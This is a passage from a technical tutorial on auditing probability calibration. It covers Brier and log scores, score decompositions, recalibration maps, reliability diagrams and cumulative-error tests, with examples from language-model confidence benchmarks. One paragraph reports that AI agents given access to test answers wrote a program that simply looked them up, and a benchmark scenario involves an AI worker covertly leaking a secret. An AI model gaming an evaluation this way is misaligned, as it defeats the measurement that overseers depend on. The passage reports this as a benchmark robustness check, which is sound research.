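The Brier score penalizes a wrong verdict at 0.999 confidence barely more than one at 0.99. The log score's penalty is 2.3 higher at 0.999 than at 0.99, and a single wrong verdict with a confidence of 1 makes the average log score infinite, regardless of the other verdicts.

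*The problem with the Brier score* criticizes the milder treatment with an example. An event has a probability of 1/10, one forecaster says 0 and another says 1/4. Their expected Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.1125, so the forecaster who calls the event impossible gets the better score. The paper concludes that nobody can trust the Brier score to pick the better forecast. That conclusion is too strong, because the honest report of 1/10 still gets the best expected score, and 0 is closer to 1/10 than 1/4 is. Whether 0 is the better forecast depends on what someone will do with it. A forecast of 0 would be terrible for an insurer but fairly harmless for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

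Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, make this dependence precise. Suppose a user acts whenever the stated probability exceeds a threshold, set by how harmful each kind of mistake is. Both scores are weighted averages of the user's losses over all thresholds, but the Brier score gives less weight than the log score to thresholds near 0 and 1, where one kind of mistake is far more harmful than the other. Ferrer and Ramos therefore recommend the log score as the default, especially when the stakes are high. However, a single error in the answer key can greatly worsen an excellent judge's log score. For example, a judge that gives 0.9999 to a verdict wrongly marked as incorrect receives a log loss of 9.2 for that verdict.

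Auditors avoid infinite scores by clipping, which means replacing probabilities outside a range such as 0.001 to 0.999 with the nearest limit. The choice of limits affects the score. With a lower limit of 0.001, a wrong verdict at a confidence of 1 scores 6.9, and with a limit of 0.000001 it scores 13.8. In the example above, clipping the forecast of 0 to 0.001 gives an expected log score of 0.69, worse than the 0.40 for a forecast of 1/4. Clipping it to 0.05 instead gives 0.35, which reverses the ranking. The clipped score is also no longer strictly proper, because it gives all probabilities beyond a limit the same score. An auditor who reports a log score for a model whose confidence is often 100 percent should therefore report the limits too.

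### Murphy's decomposition

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts. Put all cases with the same stated probability *s* into one group, let *w*ₛ be the group's share of the cases, and let *ȳ*ₛ be the share of the group in which the event happened. Within the group, the algebra from the proof above gives an average Brier score of

(*s* − *ȳ*ₛ)² + *ȳ*ₛ(1 − *ȳ*ₛ)

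The first part is the squared calibration gap. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group. Averaged over all groups, this variance equals the overall variance of the outcomes, *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*), minus the variance of the group frequencies around the base rate *ȳ*. The whole score is therefore

Brier = Σ *w*ₛ(*s* − *ȳ*ₛ)² − Σ *w*ₛ(*ȳ*ₛ − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

or

Brier = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

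The miscalibration term is the squared calibration error. Resolution measures how much outcome rates differ between the judge's groups, and it reduces the score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and equals the score of a judge that always states that rate. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) notes that resolution can at most equal uncertainty, and does so when each group's outcome rate is 0 or 1.

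For Judge A, both calibration gaps are 0.05, so the miscalibration term is 0.0025. The group frequencies of 0.90 and 0.50 each differ from the base rate by 0.20, so resolution is 0.04. The table gives the split for all four judges.

| Judge | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.95 and 0.55) | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.1725 |
| A, recalibrated (0.90 and 0.50) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
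| B (always 0.70) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| C (0.52 always wrong, 0.58 always right) | 0.2187 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0.2187 |
| D (0.49 never happens, 0.51 always happens) | 0.2401 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2401 |

Judge A gains far more from resolution than it loses through miscalibration. Judges C and D score badly only because they are miscalibrated, and recalibration could bring both their scores down to 0. No recalibration could improve Judge B's score.

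Judge D also shows why the Brier score doesn't jump when the population ECE does. A judge that always gives a probability of 1/2 has a Brier score of 0.25 on the same cases. Moving its probabilities by 0.01 changes that score by less than 0.01, even though miscalibration jumps from 0 to 0.24 and resolution from 0 to 0.25. The score changes smoothly because these two jumps nearly cancel.

Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, prove that any proper score splits into the same three parts under mild conditions. For the log score, Judge A's terms are 0.0128 − 0.1017 + 0.6109 = 0.522. The judge's gap of 0.05 contributes four times as much at 0.95 as at 0.55, whereas the Brier score treats the two gaps equally. Ferrer and Ramos show that no proper score has the absolute gap as its miscalibration term, so ordinary ECE cannot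 be a term in any such split.

### What a single score hides

A low Brier score can come from good calibration, high resolution or a base rate near 0 or 1. A forecaster who always gives a 10 percent chance to events that happen 2 percent of the time has a Brier score of 0.026. That is far better than Judge A's score, although the forecaster's probability is five times too high and doesn't distinguish more likely events from less likely ones. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns against treating a low score as evidence of good calibration, and against comparing scores from datasets with different outcome distributions. Both habits are common. Even Lane's review of calibration metrics describes lower Brier scores as meaning that a model is well calibrated.

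Gruber and Buettner point out that the Brier score's miscalibration term can never exceed the whole score, so the square root of the Brier score is an upper limit on the RMS calibration error. But the limit is loose. For Judge A, it is 0.415, while the actual error is 0.05.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, provide data for testing how far the usual reading can be trusted. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, multi-step arithmetic, recalling a specific word from a well-known text, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen language models answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that their answer was right. The main measure is the Brier score,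 and the paper states that lower values indicate better calibration.

That reading holds up fairly well across the whole range of models, where Brier score and ten-bin ECE have a rank correlation of about 0.9, but it fails for models that are closer together. The table shows six of the models and a human volunteer who had one minute per question and internet access. An added column gives the Brier score each would have got by stating their overall accuracy as their confidence for every question.

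| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
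| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score is 0.034 lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but its ECE is higher. The ECEs varied by less than 0.01 between runs. About half of the Brier score difference comes from Opus 4.5's higher accuracy, which lowers the uncertainty term. If Opus 4.5's calibration is worse, as the ECEs suggest, the rest must come from better resolution.

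Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score, 0.103, for different reasons. Gemini was right more often, so it would have scored 0.143 by giving every answer the same confidence, and varying its confidence improved on that by 0.040. Opus 4.6 improved on its own constant-confidence score by 0.079. The volunteer improved the most, by 0.103, although both models have slightly lower Brier scores. On a smoothed version of ECE, Opus 4.6 scored 0.059 and Gemini 0.115. Lower is better on both metrics.

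The ECEs are too noisy to rank the leading models. By the formula for sampling noise, a perfectly calibrated judge with a Brier score of 0.10 could have an average ECE of up to about 0.06 on one run of 200 questions with ten bins. The volunteer's ECE of 0.053 is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, and differences between ECEs in the range 0.07 to 0.09 are little evidence that one model is better calibrated than another.

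The benchmark's baseline of 0.1875 has a related problem, because it ignores each model's own accuracy. It is the expected score of a guesser who picks one of four options at random and says 25 percent. Each model, however, is predicting whether its own answer is right, so its base rate is its own accuracy. A model with 75 percent accuracy that always said 75 percent would also score exactly 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than the baseline, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues take as a sign of poor calibration. Compared with a constant forecast of their own accuracy, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out level. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse, and Sonnet 4 only slightly.

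Dividing the Brier score by the uncertainty term gives a normalised score, on which a judge that always states the base rate scores 1. Judge A scores 0.82. Normalising corrects for the base rate but not for every kind of difficulty. If the true probabilities are all close to the base rate, even a judge that states them exactly will score close to 1. Comparisons are safest when judges are scored on the same cases with the same outcomes, or against a shared reference such as a market price.

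### Splitting the score without bins

Murphy's decomposition is exact when a judge uses a few distinct values. For a judge with continuous output, auditors usually replace the groups with bins, which brings back the problems with binning. With ten bins, all of Judge C's verdicts fall into one bin, so its miscalibration and resolution both come out as practically 0. The three terms then add up to 0.2475, which is the wrong total because the formula ignores differences between probabilities within a bin. Using 15 bins instead gives the correct split.

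Bins that are too small cause the opposite error. Suppose we shuffle Judge B's 1,000 verdicts and split them into ten bins of 100. On average, chance differences between the bins produce miscalibration and resolution terms of 0.0019 each, when both should be 0. This false miscalibration is three quarters as large as that of Judge A, which really is overconfident. With one case per bin, every judge would appear to have perfect resolution.

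Ferrer and Ramos propose measuring miscalibration by the amount that recalibration improves the score. The steps are:

1. Compute the judge's average score on the test cases.
2. Fit a recalibration map on other labelled cases. If labels are scarce, use cross-validation, which splits the cases into parts and recalibrates each part with a map fitted on the rest.
3. Apply the map to the test cases and compute the score again.
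4. Subtract the new score from the old one. The difference is the calibration loss.

With plenty of data, the map for Judge A would change 0.95 to 0.90 and 0.55 to 0.50. The Brier score would fall from 0.1725 to 0.17, so the calibration loss is 0.0025, the same as Murphy's miscalibration term. That is 1.4 percent of the original score, the most a developer could gain by recalibrating. The remaining 0.17 reflects the judge's resolution and the difficulty of the cases.

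On real data, this measure can differ greatly from ECE. In a voice-comparison dataset called FVCAUS, a classifier's normalised log score was 1.97, almost twice as bad as always stating the base rate, and recalibration reduced it to 0.008. Miscalibration accounted for nearly the whole loss, but the ECE was only 0.086. In another test, GPT-2, an early language model, classified the sentiment of short texts after seeing four examples. Its normalised log score was 1.07, worse than the base rate, but recalibration reduced it to 0.40, which shows that the model's original outputs contained useful information.

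Gruber and Buettner explain why the change in score measures only calibration when the map is one-to-one. Such a map changes the value assigned to each group but keeps the same cases together. Resolution and uncertainty depend only on how the cases are grouped, so the whole change must come from the miscalibration term. A map that merges groups can also reduce resolution. For example, changing both of Judge A's values to 0.70 would make it perfectly calibrated but raise its Brier score from 0.1725 to 0.21.

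They also compared ways of estimating how much recalibration improves image classifiers. Most of the usual calibration errors, including ECE, gave estimates that depended on the size of the test set, and on small test sets they sometimes suggested that recalibration had made a classifier worse. An estimate based on the Brier score stayed stable, but it measures only the improvement, not how much miscalibration remains.

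### Dependence on the recalibration method

The error left after recalibration matters because no map corrects every kind of error. Ferrer and Ramos tried several maps on simulated judges whose calibration they controlled. One was histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin. With 400 cases, this map fitted chance variation. Under cross-validation, it made a perfectly calibrated judge's score worse, so the calibration loss was negative. When they fitted and tested the map on the same cases, as ECE in effect does, the calibration loss indicated a problem that did not exist.

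Temperature scaling also cannot correct a judge that assumes the wrong base rate, because it only makes probabilities more or less extreme. In a simulation with ten possible labels, it left most of that error uncorrected. A slightly more flexible map worked well. For yes-or-no outcomes, this map is Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by one fitted number and adds another.

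Platt scaling can miss miscalibration because it can only produce a smooth curve that rises or falls throughout. The judge in the earlier example gave 100 verdicts each at 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, of which 85, 70 and 85 were correct. The best Platt curve for these verdicts is almost flat at 0.80, which gives a calibration loss of about 0.0017. Grouping the verdicts by value gives a miscalibration term of 0.0067, four times as much. Isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing map, would also miss the dip at 0.80.

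Calibration loss is therefore best understood as the miscalibration that a particular map can repair. If it is clearly positive on cases not used to fit the map, the judge is miscalibrated. If it is near 0, the judge may be well calibrated, or the map may be unable to repair its miscalibration. Trying several maps helps, but picking the best of many on the test data brings back the bias, so the final figure should come from fresh cases.

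With some methods, it is hard to tell whether a better score comes from calibration or resolution. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) calibrates ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. It fits two numbers, one for how extreme each model's probabilities are and one for how much the models disagree. It reduced the log score by up to 15 percent compared with existing calibration methods. But the averaged probability doesn't show how much the models disagree, and JUCAL uses that disagreement, so some of the gain may come from new information rather than better calibration.

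*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) reports a test in which Google's Gemma 4 31B model worked through 201 tasks from Tau2-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, and stated at each step how likely it was to succeed. Most of its estimates were near 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Its average log score was 5.66 worse than that of a constant forecast of the success rate. Platt scaling improved the score by 5.67, which left it only 0.008 better than the constant forecast, and changed AUROC by 0.010. Almost all of the loss was therefore miscalibration, and the estimates had hardly any resolution.

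The size of that improvement deserves some caution. A failed task at a confidence of 0.95 adds a loss of only 3.0, so an average loss above 5.66 must come largely from failures at confidences of almost exactly 1, where the score depends heavily on the clipping limit. The more robust finding is that the recalibrated forecasts barely beat the constant.

Ferrer and Ramos conclude from the decomposition that nobody should use calibration metrics to choose between systems. In one of their comparisons, a well-calibrated image classifier had a normalised log score of 0.101 on CIFAR-10. Another classifier had a better score, 0.092, even though 20 percent of its loss came from miscalibration, and it also did better on all three decision problems they tried. Their argument is convincing for choosing a system to use as it stands, as long as the score weights mistakes in a way that suits the user. But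 an auditor often wants to know something else, such as whether a grader's "90 percent" judgments are right about 90 percent of the time, which the total score doesn't measure.

### Scoring against known probabilities

Much of the difficulty comes from having only one outcome per case. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using invented cases. It has three simulated worlds, in which a model reads a short memo and predicts whether a paper will be accepted, whether an AI worker has leaked a secret, or whether a company will default on its debts. A program draws all the facts of a case at random and applies a fixed rule to determine the outcome, but the memo reveals only some of the facts. The true probability given the memo is the total probability of the situations that fit the memo and lead to a yes, divided by the total probability of all situations that fit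 the memo.

The world with the AI worker shows how this works. The secret is one letter of the alphabet. Half of the time, the worker hides it at a certain position in an otherwise random file name. Suppose the memo narrows the secret down to eight letters, and the letter at that position is one of the eight. If the worker hid the secret, each of the eight letters was equally likely to appear there, with probability 1/8. If not, that particular letter had a probability of 1/26. The probability of a leak is therefore

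(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 26/34 ≈ 0.765

If the letter isn't one of the eight, the probability is 0.

The benchmark scores a stated probability *p* by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true probability *θ*:

*θ* ln(*θ*/*p*) + (1 − *θ*) ln((1 − *θ*)/(1 − *p*))

This is the expected log score of *p* minus the expected log score of the truth. Unlike an ordinary score, it uses no outcomes, so luck in individual cases doesn't affect it. It also removes the unavoidable part of the loss, so a perfect judge scores 0 however hard the cases are. It protects against some forms of cheating too. Dai and colleagues let AI agents write prediction programs with access to the test answers. One program looked the answers up and was right every time, but its expected accuracy against the true probabilities was 96.1 percent, below the 97.5 percent achievable from the memos.

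Knowing the true probabilities does not by itself separate calibration from resolution. A model that always states the base rate is calibrated but has a positive KL divergence, equal to the information in the memos that it fails to use. In the peer-review world, 24.1 percent of papers are accepted. A constant forecast at that rate has a divergence of about 0.36, calculated from the published figures, when the memo leaves out one of the eight quality factors. In that setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.199 without examples but averaged 0.411 with 50 labelled examples, which is worse than the constant forecast. Jev, a model that returns probabilities directly instead of writing text, improved from 0.248 to 0.203 with the same examples. The divergence alone does not show whether Luna became overconfident or began to rely on irrelevant details. To find out, an auditor could average the true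 probabilities at each stated value and apply the decomposition.

Clipping also remains necessary. In their comparison of 16 models, Dai and colleagues clip stated probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which affected 1,149 of 42,300 probabilities. Of these, 731 came from one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. They made up 27 percent of its answers, so its position in the ranking may depend on the limits chosen.

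The simulated worlds are also useful for testing the auditor's tools. When Dai and colleagues estimated calibration errors within subgroups from ordinary yes-or-no outcomes, even the true probabilities had a positive estimated error at every sample size they tried. But the memos follow fixed templates and the rules are artificial, so a model's score in these worlds doesn't show how good its probabilities would be for real papers or companies.

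## Reliability diagrams and plots of cumulative error

A Brier score or a calibration loss doesn't show whether a judge's probabilities are too high or too low, or where on the scale the errors lie. Auditors usually check this with a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. The diagram has the problems of binning, and there are two good ways to avoid them.

### The binned diagram

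An auditor builds the standard version as follows:

1. Put the cases into bins, as for binned ECE.
2. For each bin, plot a point. Its horizontal position is the average stated probability in the bin, and its height is the share of cases with *Y* = 1.
3. Draw the diagonal, on which the two numbers are equal.
4. Add an error bar to each point and a histogram of the stated probabilities underneath.

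A point below the diagonal means that the probabilities in that bin are too high, and a point above it means that they are too low. Judge A's points are at (0.55, 0.50) and (0.95, 0.90), both 0.05 below the diagonal. If the points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, the judge's probabilities are too extreme. The opposite pattern means they are not extreme enough.

Some authors instead place each point at the centre of its bin, but Lane warns that this can mislead. Suppose every verdict in the bin from 0.9 to 1 has a confidence of 0.99, and 99 percent are right. A point at the bin's centre, 0.95, would lie 0.04 above the diagonal even though the judge is perfectly calibrated on these verdicts.

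The histogram matters because readers give every point the same visual weight. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, and 960 of them have a confidence near 0.95 and are right 95 percent of the time. The other 40 are split evenly among four lower bins, each with a gap of 0.2 between confidence and accuracy. Four of the five points lie far from the diagonal, so the judge looks badly calibrated, but its binned ECE is only 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008. With only ten verdicts in a bin, a gap of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

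Error bars help, but the usual formula for the standard error, √(*ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)/*n*), is unreliable in the smallest bins. If three of four cases are a yes, the point is at 0.75, with a standard error of 0.22. If all four are a yes, the formula gives a standard error of 0, so the point looks completely certain even though it is one of the least reliable in the diagram.

*Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) shows how much a reliability diagram can depend on the choice of bins. It plots 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. The same forecasts gave drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and a sparsely filled bin produced a sharp upward spike. Equal-mass bins were also unstable, because the same forecast value often occurs several times at the edge of a bin.

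### Pooling cases until the frequencies stop falling

One remedy is to smooth the curve with a kernel instead of binning. Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data choose the groups. They call their method CORP, for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm. It assumes that events with higher stated probabilities happen at least as often as events with lower ones. Isotonic regression then finds, among all curves that never fall, the one with the smallest mean squared distance from the outcomes. The PAV algorithm computes it:

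1. Sort the cases by stated probability and give each distinct value its own group.
2. Go up the list. Whenever a group has a lower share of yes outcomes than the group before it, merge the two.
3. Compare the merged group with the one before it, and merge again if its share is still lower.
4. Stop at the end of the list, when the shares no longer fall anywhere.

Here is the result for eight forecasts:

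| Stated probability | Outcome | CORP estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The outcomes at 0.2 and 0.3 are in the right order. The 0 at 0.4 is lower than the 1 at 0.3, so those two cases merge into a group with a share of 1/2. The 0 at 0.5 is lower than that share, so it joins the group and the share becomes 1/3. The outcomes at 0.6 and 0.7 are also in order, but the 0 at 0.8 is lower than the 1 at 0.7, so those two cases merge. Their share of 1/2 is lower than the 1 at 0.6, so that case joins too and the share becomes 2/3. The case at 0.9 stays on its own.

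The CORP diagram plots the estimates against the stated probabilities and joins them with straight lines. Each flat stretch is a bin the algorithm chose. One of the Niamey forecasts came from the European weather centre's ensemble of 52 simulations. Its CORP curve is flat at 0.125 for forecasts between 9/52 and 20/52, and at 0.481 for those between 21/52 and 42/52. A forecast of 20/52, or about 0.38, was therefore much too high.

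The algorithm can make only a limited number of small groups, because every group must have a different share and small groups offer few possible shares. A single case can only have a share of 0 or 1, a group of two adds only 1/2, and a group of three adds only 1/3 and 2/3. With 18 cases, there can be at most seven groups, with shares of 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) worked out the general maximum in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*. It is close to 0.88 × *n*^(2/3) for *n* cases, and is 89 groups for 1,000 cases.

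In simulations, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the CORP curve was closer to the true frequencies than binned estimates at every sample size they tried, except when the true frequencies hardly varied with the judge's stated probabilities. In that case, using very few bins did slightly better.

### A score decomposition from the same curve

The CORP estimates also give a way to split any proper score. Let *S* be the judge's average score, *S*꜀ the average score of the CORP estimates on the same cases, and *S*ᵣ the score from always stating the base rate. Then

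*S* = (*S* − *S*꜀) − (*S*ᵣ − *S*꜀) + *S*ᵣ

or

score = miscalibration (MCB) − discrimination (DSC) + uncertainty (UNC)

For the eight forecasts, the Brier score is 0.230, the CORP estimates score 0.167, and the base rate of 1/2 scores 0.250. MCB is therefore 0.063, DSC is 0.083 and UNC is 0.250. Murphy's decomposition, with each distinct forecast value as its own group, gives a miscalibration term of 0.230 and a resolution of 0.250, because every group contains a single outcome. The two decompositions agree when the observed frequencies never fall as the stated probability rises.

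MCB and DSC are never negative, which Dimitriadis and colleagues show is not generally true with other recalibration maps. This is their decomposition for the rain forecasts:

| Forecast | Brier score | MCB | DSC | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
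| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The ensemble scored worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, but only because it was miscalibrated. It separated wet days from dry ones better than the climate forecast did. The statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration but also some of the discrimination.

MCB is biased upward because the PAV algorithm fits and scores the same cases. If a judge never repeats a probability and never gives a probability of 0 or 1, its MCB is positive in every sample, even if the judge is perfectly calibrated. An auditor can estimate this bias by computing MCB for a simulated calibrated judge. With only 92 days, differences of a few thousandths between forecasts mean little. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) develops tests for whether two forecasters differ in miscalibration or discrimination.

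*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the CORP estimates always have a calibration error of exactly 0 on the cases used to fit them. Rossellini and colleagues proved that when an auditor uses these estimates to recalibrate a judge, the population ECE on new cases also shrinks to 0 as the fitting sample grows, whatever the relation between stated probability and outcome. But their bound shrinks only about as fast as 1 over the sixth root of the number of cases. With a million cases, that is 0.1 before a further logarithmic factor, so the bound guarantees little about an audit of ordinary size.

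### Uncertainty bands

An auditor also needs to know how far chance alone could move the curve from the diagonal. Dimitriadis and colleagues offer two kinds of band, both of which assume independent cases:

- **Consistency bands** lie around the diagonal. The auditor draws artificial outcomes from the stated probabilities, recomputes the CORP curve many times, and keeps the middle 90 percent of its values at each stated probability. Where the real curve leaves the band, calibration is doubtful.
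- **Confidence bands** lie around the CORP curve. The auditor draws the artificial outcomes from the CORP estimates instead, and the band indicates where the true frequencies may be.

Each band applies to one stated probability at a time. A calibrated judge's curve has a 10 percent chance of leaving a 90 percent consistency band at any given point and a larger chance of leaving it somewhere on the scale, so a single short excursion is weak evidence of miscalibration.

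*Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) cites theoretical results that resampling does not work reliably for isotonic regression, even in large samples. This objection applies to the confidence bands but does not apply to the consistency bands, because those start from known probabilities. In the 2021 paper's simulations, both kinds of band had roughly the right coverage or slightly more, so the confidence bands may work well enough in practice, but their coverage is not guaranteed.

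The 2022 paper constructs a band that holds for the whole curve at once, assuming only that the curve never falls. Suppose 100 cases have stated probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5, and 30 of them turn out to be yes. These outcomes give upper and lower limits for the average true frequency across the 100 cases. The true frequency at 0.4 can't be higher than this average, so the upper limit also applies at 0.4 and everywhere below it. Similarly, the lower limit applies at 0.5 and everywhere above it. The method computes these limits for every run of neighbouring cases, with an allowance for the number of runs, and keeps the tightest limits at each point.

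Such a band lets an auditor conclude that a judge is well enough calibrated, which an ordinary significance test can't establish. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues tried it on three models that predict low birth weight, using a million US births set aside for validation. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which is traditional and based on bins, rejected calibration for all three with p-values of practically zero, but for one of them the new band contained the whole diagonal. Where that model predicted a 5 percent risk, the true risk was between 4.6 and 6.7 percent, according to the band. A doctor might accept that error, even though the true risk could be a third higher than the stated one.

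The band needs at least 5,000 cases to be usefully narrow, partly because it is wider than its guarantee requires. In simulations that met the assumption, 95 percent bands covered the true curve more than 99.8 percent of the time.

### When the true frequencies fall

Most of these methods depend on the assumption that frequency never falls as stated probability rises. Dimitriadis and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that practitioners routinely dismiss falling estimates as artefacts. The assumption is usually sensible, but it can hide real errors. For the earlier judge whose accuracy dips from 85 to 70 percent at 0.80, PAV merges the verdicts at 0.75 and 0.80 into one group with an accuracy of 77.5 percent. The diagram shows a flat stretch that crosses the diagonal, and MCB is 0.0029, less than half of the 0.0067 found by grouping the verdicts by value.

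*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes that a CORP diagram shows a flat stretch wherever the observed frequency falls as the judge's probability rises. But flat stretches also appear when the judge can't tell the cases apart, or when the sample is small. To find the cause, the auditor can look at the raw frequencies at probabilities the judge has used many times.

The band from 2022 can also test the assumption that the true curve never falls, because the band's upper and lower limits can cross if it does. They crossed for one of the birth-weight models at predictions between 0.1 and 2.7 percent. The test needs a lot of data. In one simulation, the true frequency fell from about 0.64 to 0.36 across the middle of the scale, and the test detected this in only 14 percent of samples of 1,024 cases, but in 81 percent of samples of 2,048. With a few hundred labels, an auditor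 mostly has to assume that the curve doesn't fall.

### Adding up the errors

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, recommend a plot that needs neither bins nor this assumption. The auditor sorts the cases by stated probability and keeps a running total of *Y* − *p*. For the eight forecasts:

| Stated probability | Outcome | *Y* − *p* | Running total |
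|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The plot shows *C*ₖ against *k*/*N*, where *N* is the number of cases and *C*ₖ is the sum of *Y* − *p* over the first *k* cases, divided by *N*. The slope between any two points is the average of *Y* − *p* for the cases between them. The graph therefore falls where the probabilities are too high, rises where they are too low, and stays roughly level where the judge is calibrated. Its height at a single point doesn't measure calibration there. For Judge A, the graph falls from 0 to −0.05 with a constant slope of −0.05.

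Two statistics summarise the graph:

Kolmogorov–Smirnov = largest value of |*C*ₖ|

Kuiper = largest *C*ₖ − smallest *C*ₖ, counting the starting value *C*₀ = 0

In the example, the running total reaches 0.5 and −0.5, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.5/8 = 0.0625 and the Kuiper statistic is 1/8 = 0.125. The Kuiper statistic is also the largest total error over any unbroken run of cases, divided by *N*. Here that run covers the stated probabilities from 0.4 to 0.8, which add up to 3, but only two events happened.

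When cases have tied probabilities, their order can change the graph. If Judge B's correct verdicts all come first in the file, the graph climbs to 0.21 and comes back down. Tygert (2022), in *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation*, gives two solutions: put tied cases in random order, or replace them with a single point that has their average outcome and combined weight. Averaging gives Judge B a score of 0.

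### Judging whether the graph strays too far

If the judge is calibrated and the outcomes are independent, each error averages 0 and the running total is a random walk. The standard deviation of its final value, after division by *N*, is

σ = (1/*N*) × √( Σ *p*(1 − *p*) )

In large samples, the graph divided by σ behaves like Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, whose distribution mathematicians know exactly. After division by σ, a calibrated judge's Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic averages about 1.25 and its Kuiper statistic about 1.60. Tygert's formulas give 5 percent thresholds of about 2.24 and 2.50, respectively.

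For the eight forecasts, σ is 0.156 and the ratios are 0.4 and 0.8, so there is no sign of miscalibration. For Judge A, σ is 0.012 and both ratios are 4.1, which is strong evidence of overconfidence. Tygert checked the method on 100,000 simulated data sets for each of several settings. It was somewhat conservative with 100 cases and close to exact with 10,000. Averaging tied cases makes it more conservative when a judge uses only a few values, because the graph has fewer points where it can reach an extreme.

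Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues applied both statistics to an image classifier, using about 1,300 photographs of each kind of object. The photographs came from a standard training set, so the results illustrate the method but don't show how well calibrated the classifier is on new photographs.

| Object | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Divided by σ | Kuiper | Divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night snake | 0.081 | 6.6 | 0.083 | 6.8 |
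| Sidewinder | 0.071 | 5.4 | 0.108 | 8.3 |
| Husky | 0.055 | 4.3 | 0.067 | 5.2 |
| Wild boar | 0.116 | 10.1 | 0.117 | 10.2 |

All four are clearly miscalibrated. For the night snake, binned ECE ranged from about 0.1 to about 0.4 depending on the number of equal-width bins, while the cumulative statistics required no such choice. *Calibrating LLM Judges* uses a version of the Kuiper statistic as its main measure for AI graders, on the grounds that it is more stable than ECE.

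### What the cumulative statistics miss

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues conclude that binned errors are "unreliable and largely unusable". Their theorems show that if the number of cases per bin stays fixed, the binned error of a calibrated judge never shrinks to 0, however large the sample. In their experiment, with 16 cases in every bin, calibrated and miscalibrated judges got similar binned scores. This is a harsh test, because few auditors would use bins of 16 with a million cases. If the bins grow with the sample, as under the cube-root rule, the noise shrinks. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also found the binned errors fairly stable from 8 to 1,024 bins on the full set of 1.28 million photographs.

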